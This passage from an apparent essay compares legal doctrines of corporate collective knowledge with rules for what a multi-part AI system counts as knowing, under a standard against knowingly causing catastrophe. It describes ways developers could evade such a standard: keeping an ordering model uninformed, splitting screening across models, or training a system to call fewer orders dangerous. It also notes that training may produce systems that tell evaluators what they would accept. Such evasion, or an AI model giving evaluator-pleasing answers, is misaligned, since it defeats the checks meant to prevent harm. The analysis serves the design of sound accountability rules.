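*Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes several critics who say that the doctrine punishes negligence as though it were knowledge. Another appeals court took a similar view in 2010, in a case about false claims for government money. It held that pooling would create liability for "a type of loose constructive knowledge" that the law in question didn't allow, according to *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026). Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law treats someone as having, whether or not they have it. Justice Department officials also indicated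 in 2025 that they don't want to hold companies liable for knowledge that is spread thinly among employees.

Legal writers disagree about how widely courts accept the doctrine. Diamantis writes that most federal appeals courts are unfriendly to it, whereas *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes it as widely adopted. Part of the disagreement may come from conflating what a company knew with what it intended. According to Nyquist and colleagues, courts have sometimes pooled employees' knowledge to establish what a company knew, but have generally refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge to establish a guilty intention.

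The bank's conviction may not have required pooling its employees' knowledge. According to the First Circuit's opinion, two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the reporting rule, and a former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist and colleagues therefore think the court seems to have relied on that head teller's own state of mind. Diamantis, by contrast, presents the case as one in which no employee knew about both. The ruling is good evidence that the court approved of pooling, but a poor example of a case where no single employee knew all the relevant facts.

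Pooling also produces less than its supporters need. Diamantis imagines two tellers at different branches who each pay $5,500 to the same customer, while a third employee knows that the bank must report totals above $10,000. Pooling what they know gives the bank these three facts, but not the total of $11,000 or the conclusion that it has to file a report. To get those, a court must also credit the bank with inferences from the facts. Without a limit on these inferences, the bank becomes logically omniscient, like any group with distributed knowledge. Supporters can limit the doctrine to easy inferences, but they then have to say how easy, which is much the same problem as deciding how little effort a step must take.

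### Four cases

The five rules give different results for four cases described earlier: the two facts about Larkfield's director that the payment model never combined, the calculator that a model needed but didn't call, the line width that Claude used without any number appearing in its J-space, and the payment to account 41.

| What counts as known | Larkfield: the payee is a fraudster | Calculator: the model needs it | Line width | Account 41: the bank forbids the payment |
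|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any part's information | No, because no part drew the conclusion | Yes, if the probe reads the model's own assessment | Yes | No, because each part had only half |
| Information that guides the action | No | No, if the signal has no effect | Yes | No |
| Information available for a named purpose | Not for approving at once; probably for approving after written reasoning | Not for deciding whether to call the tool | Yes for breaking lines; for reporting, once someone asks | Not for making payments |
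| Information one cheap step away | Probably, because one written sentence might be enough | Doubtful, because asking the model often fails | Yes | Yes, if the planner can search the store |
| Everything the parts imply together | Yes | Yes, if the probe reads the model's own assessment | Yes | Yes |

The any-part rule excuses both failures in which two facts had to be combined, even though it looks very inclusive. It does imply that the bank's system knew who owned account 41. But a standard about catastrophes depends on whether the system knew that its action would be catastrophic, and reaching that conclusion may require facts that are spread across several parts.

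The verdicts on the calculator are uncertain because it is unclear whether the probe read an assessment the model had made, and whether the model's behaviour depended on that assessment. The last row also stretches the idea of pooling, because courts pool the knowledge of employees, who know things individually. Treating the layers of one network as members of a group requires a further argument.

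### What the standard would forbid

The choice of rule matters most for a system that could do serious harm. Suppose a screening model identifies a DNA sequence as dangerous, but a separate model orders it without receiving that finding. Whether the order violates the standard of never knowingly doing something catastrophic depends on which of these rules applies.

If only information that guides the action counts, the order complies. Information that an order is catastrophic will normally stop a well-meaning system from placing it, so this standard would forbid only deliberate harm and cases in which a system takes the danger into account and goes ahead anyway. Those may be the cases people fear most, but the standard also gives developers the clearest reason to keep the ordering model uninformed. Diamantis thinks the usual legal requirement to find one employee who knew everything similarly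 encourages companies to leave information scattered. Simon, in *Wrongs of Ignorance and Ambiguity*, describes deliberate ignorance as a recurring theme in scandals from Watergate to Enron.

If any part's information counts, the order is a violation as soon as the screening model identifies the danger. To comply, a developer would have to bring every such finding to the decisions it affects, or build an overseer of the kind Christiano wants. This gives developers a strong incentive to connect the parts, but also a reason not to have a screening model, since without one no part would identify the danger. Diamantis points out that companies face this problem with internal audits, which help prevent crimes but can also produce the knowledge that makes the company's conduct criminal. A developer could even divide the screening among several models so that none of them reached the conclusion alone.

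A standard that names a purpose could forbid any order that the system would call dangerous if asked. This is practical because testers can ask before the system places an order. But the developer might respond by training the system to call fewer orders dangerous. Even a well-meaning developer has reason to worry about Friedl and colleagues' theorem, since training may have produced a system that gives the answers its evaluators would have accepted.

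If a system counts as knowing whatever it could easily look up, the order would be forbidden whenever a routine query would have returned the screening result. Cutting the automatic link between the models would no longer be enough to excuse the developer, but making the query difficult might be, for example by storing the results in a form that is slow to search. Diamantis's comparison with similar companies is an odd account of knowledge, but it is useful here. If most comparable labs can make the check easily, a developer who has made it difficult shouldn't benefit from the difficulty.

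Pooling would forbid every order whose danger follows from information anywhere in the system. No developer could be sure of complying, because it might take a very long chain of reasoning to infer the danger. Diamantis quotes a court's warning that attributing every employee's knowledge to a company "would likely paralyze" it. Pooling removes the advantage of disconnecting parts of a system, but it gives developers a reason to hold less information. They might delete old records, or pay another company to do the screening and argue that its findings belong to a different system.

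### Badly built without having known

People often want to say that a system knew because they want to hold someone responsible. Diamantis's example of a gas pipeline shows why knowledge and responsibility need not go together. The pipeline explodes and kills several people. Office staff knew the safety rules and field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline, but nobody knew both. A technical fault that no one could have discovered might have kept the two groups out of contact. Managers might have decided that linking the groups was too expensive. Or an executive might have cut an existing link to protect the company from prosecution.

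The staff could know the same things in all three versions, but the company behaved worse in some than in others. It did nothing wrong if the fault was undetectable, and it behaved very badly if the executive cut the link. The same is true of account 41. The lookup might have failed because a cable broke, or because an engineer removed it after it had delayed too many profitable payments. If we say that the system knew about the ban only in the second case, we make its knowledge depend on the engineer's motives.

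The law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a person counts as knowing something if they believe it is very probably true and take steps to avoid confirming it. But as Diamantis observes, the doctrine is about people who keep themselves ignorant, whereas the executive in his example kept other people ignorant. The engineer who removed the lookup is in a similar position to the executive. The engineer knew that the planner would probably pay some blocked firms as a result, and we can blame the engineer for that without supposing that the planner knew anything.

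Besides deciding what the bank knew, the jury in *Bank of New England* had to decide whether it had acted wilfully. One way to establish this was to show "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting rules. The judge told the jurors to consider how the bank had informed its employees of the law and checked that they followed it. Nyquist and colleagues add that civil courts have left open the possibility of a similar argument against companies whose structure prevents them from learning relevant facts.

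A standard for AI could separate the two questions in the same way. One rule would forbid a system from taking an action if the part that chooses the action has information that it is catastrophic. Another would require developers to make sure that warnings reach the parts of the system that make the relevant decisions. If nobody had connected the screening model to the ordering model, the system would comply with the first rule, but the developer would have broken the second.

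The rule for developers covers every case in which a warning failed to arrive, but the rule about knowing would still be needed for cases in which the warning did arrive. Connecting the screening model would fix a system that ordered dangerous DNA because it lacked the finding, but not one that had the finding and placed the order anyway.
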